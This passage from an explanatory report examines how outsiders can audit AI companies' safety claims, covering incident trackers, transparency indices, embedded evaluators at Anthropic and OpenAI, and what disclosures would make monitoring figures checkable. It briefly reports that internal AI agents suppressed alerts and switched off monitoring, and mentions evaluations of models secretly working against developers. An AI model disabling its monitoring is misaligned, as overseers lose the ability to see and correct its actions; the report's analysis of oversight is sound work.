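Total use by industry and region would be a sensible place to start, because it is cheap to collect and reveals almost nothing about individuals. But linking the data would not alone prove cause and effect, because regions that adopt AI early differ from others in many ways.

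### What outsiders can check now

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AI Incident Database and MIT's AI Incident Tracker are three public collections of AI incidents. Each has its own criteria for inclusion, so their totals aren't comparable. They are most useful for finding earlier examples of a fault and for checking whether a company has left a known incident out of its own disclosures.

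*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues) scored 13 companies on how much they disclose. The average was 40 points out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies were most secretive about their training data, their computing power, and the use and impact of their models after release. The drop may exaggerate the loss of openness, because the 2025 edition added new companies and new questions, including some about usage data and monitoring.

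The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) grades companies' safety practices more broadly. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, partly for its transparency, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. A company can earn credit for publishing a rate of harmful responses even if its classifier misses half of those responses, so a good grade doesn't mean that the company's figures are correct.

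To check a rate, researchers need conversation logs. They can use donated ones, such as WildChat, but Stein and colleagues warn that users who know they are sharing their chats aren't a representative sample. Suppose 0.2% of conversations involve severe distress, and people donate 10% of their ordinary conversations but only 2% of the distressed ones. Distress will then appear in 0.04% of the donated conversations, a fifth of the true rate.

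Companies can instead let researchers study company data, as Anthropic did in its 2026 pilot, though those researchers could not read the conversations to check the sorting for errors.

Auditors can examine a company's reasoning as well as its data. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) concluded that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR found that a survey on the use of the model provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size, framing and question wording. A company's own staff may find it hard to make this kind of criticism in public.

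Auditors often work under conditions set by the company they audit. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication. METR disclosed these conditions at the top of the report, so readers can at least take them into account.

Prosecutors can demand records, but they may not get a full answer. California complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*, 2026). OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had engaged constructively with the state and would continue to share information (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

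### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access similar to that of employees. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Later that month, both companies signed a voluntary White House accord in which they promised, among other things, to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

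Anthropic has so far gone further. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and access roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may object to them publicly.

OpenAI announced agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Its assessments are narrower, as the table shows. The details come from Reuters, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) and the blogger TheZvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

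| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The section of a risk report on chemical and biological weapons | Needs approval to publish |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Lasts four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can interview |
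| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Covers a single run, with a broader study of monitoring still under negotiation |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Lasts six weeks; can't publish results about models used only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

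These investigations are useful. OpenAI can't demand that Apollo remove a finding just because it is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But the evaluators don't have the access that Altman promised. TheZvi points out that they can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of them is assigned to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments.

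Evaluators also need employees to speak freely. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputed this. Either way, remaining staff may now be more careful about what they tell evaluators.

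Anthropic's arrangements have a different weakness, which is its commercial ties to an evaluator. Anthropic wants evaluators to have no financial dependence on it, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. But it will pay the consultancy Accenture for the evaluation, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. Several evaluators have signed an open letter against such ties.

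The assessments concentrate on emergent behaviour, especially the danger that a model will work against its developer. Outside scrutiny of monitoring is valuable here because OpenAI disclosed in October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, according to the Associated Press. The same evaluators are much less able to check claims about overreliance. METR can't see Anthropic's customer data, so it could not check a published rate of emotional reliance against a sample of conversations.

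### What a company would have to publish

For outsiders to check a claim that monitoring has made people safer, the company would have to publish at least five things:

- Population: which users, products and dates the figure covers, whom it leaves out, and whether it counts users, conversations or messages.
- Definition: what counts as a case, with the instructions given to the classifier and some borderline examples.
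- Classifier error: precision and recall on a sample that people have checked, with the size of the sample and the uncertainty.
- Baseline: the rate before the change, measured in the same way on comparable conversations.
- Outcome: what happened to people afterwards, compared with similar people whom the change did not affect.

OpenAI's claim of an 80% reduction in undesired replies about emotional reliance came without the starting rate, the classifiers' error rates or any outcome.

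None of this requires a company to publish private conversations. It could release the totals and let an auditor read a random sample under a confidentiality agreement. The auditor would need to draw the sample themselves and be free to publish the result. Otherwise, the company could choose which conversations to show and which findings to release.

A company making a checkable claim might report that undesired replies fell from 2% to 0.4% in random samples of adults' conversations, and that clinicians had corrected both figures for classifier errors. It might also report that users randomly assigned the new model were just as lonely three months later as those who kept the old one. The company could then truthfully announce an 80% fall in undesired replies, and readers would also know that the new model had not made users less lonely.
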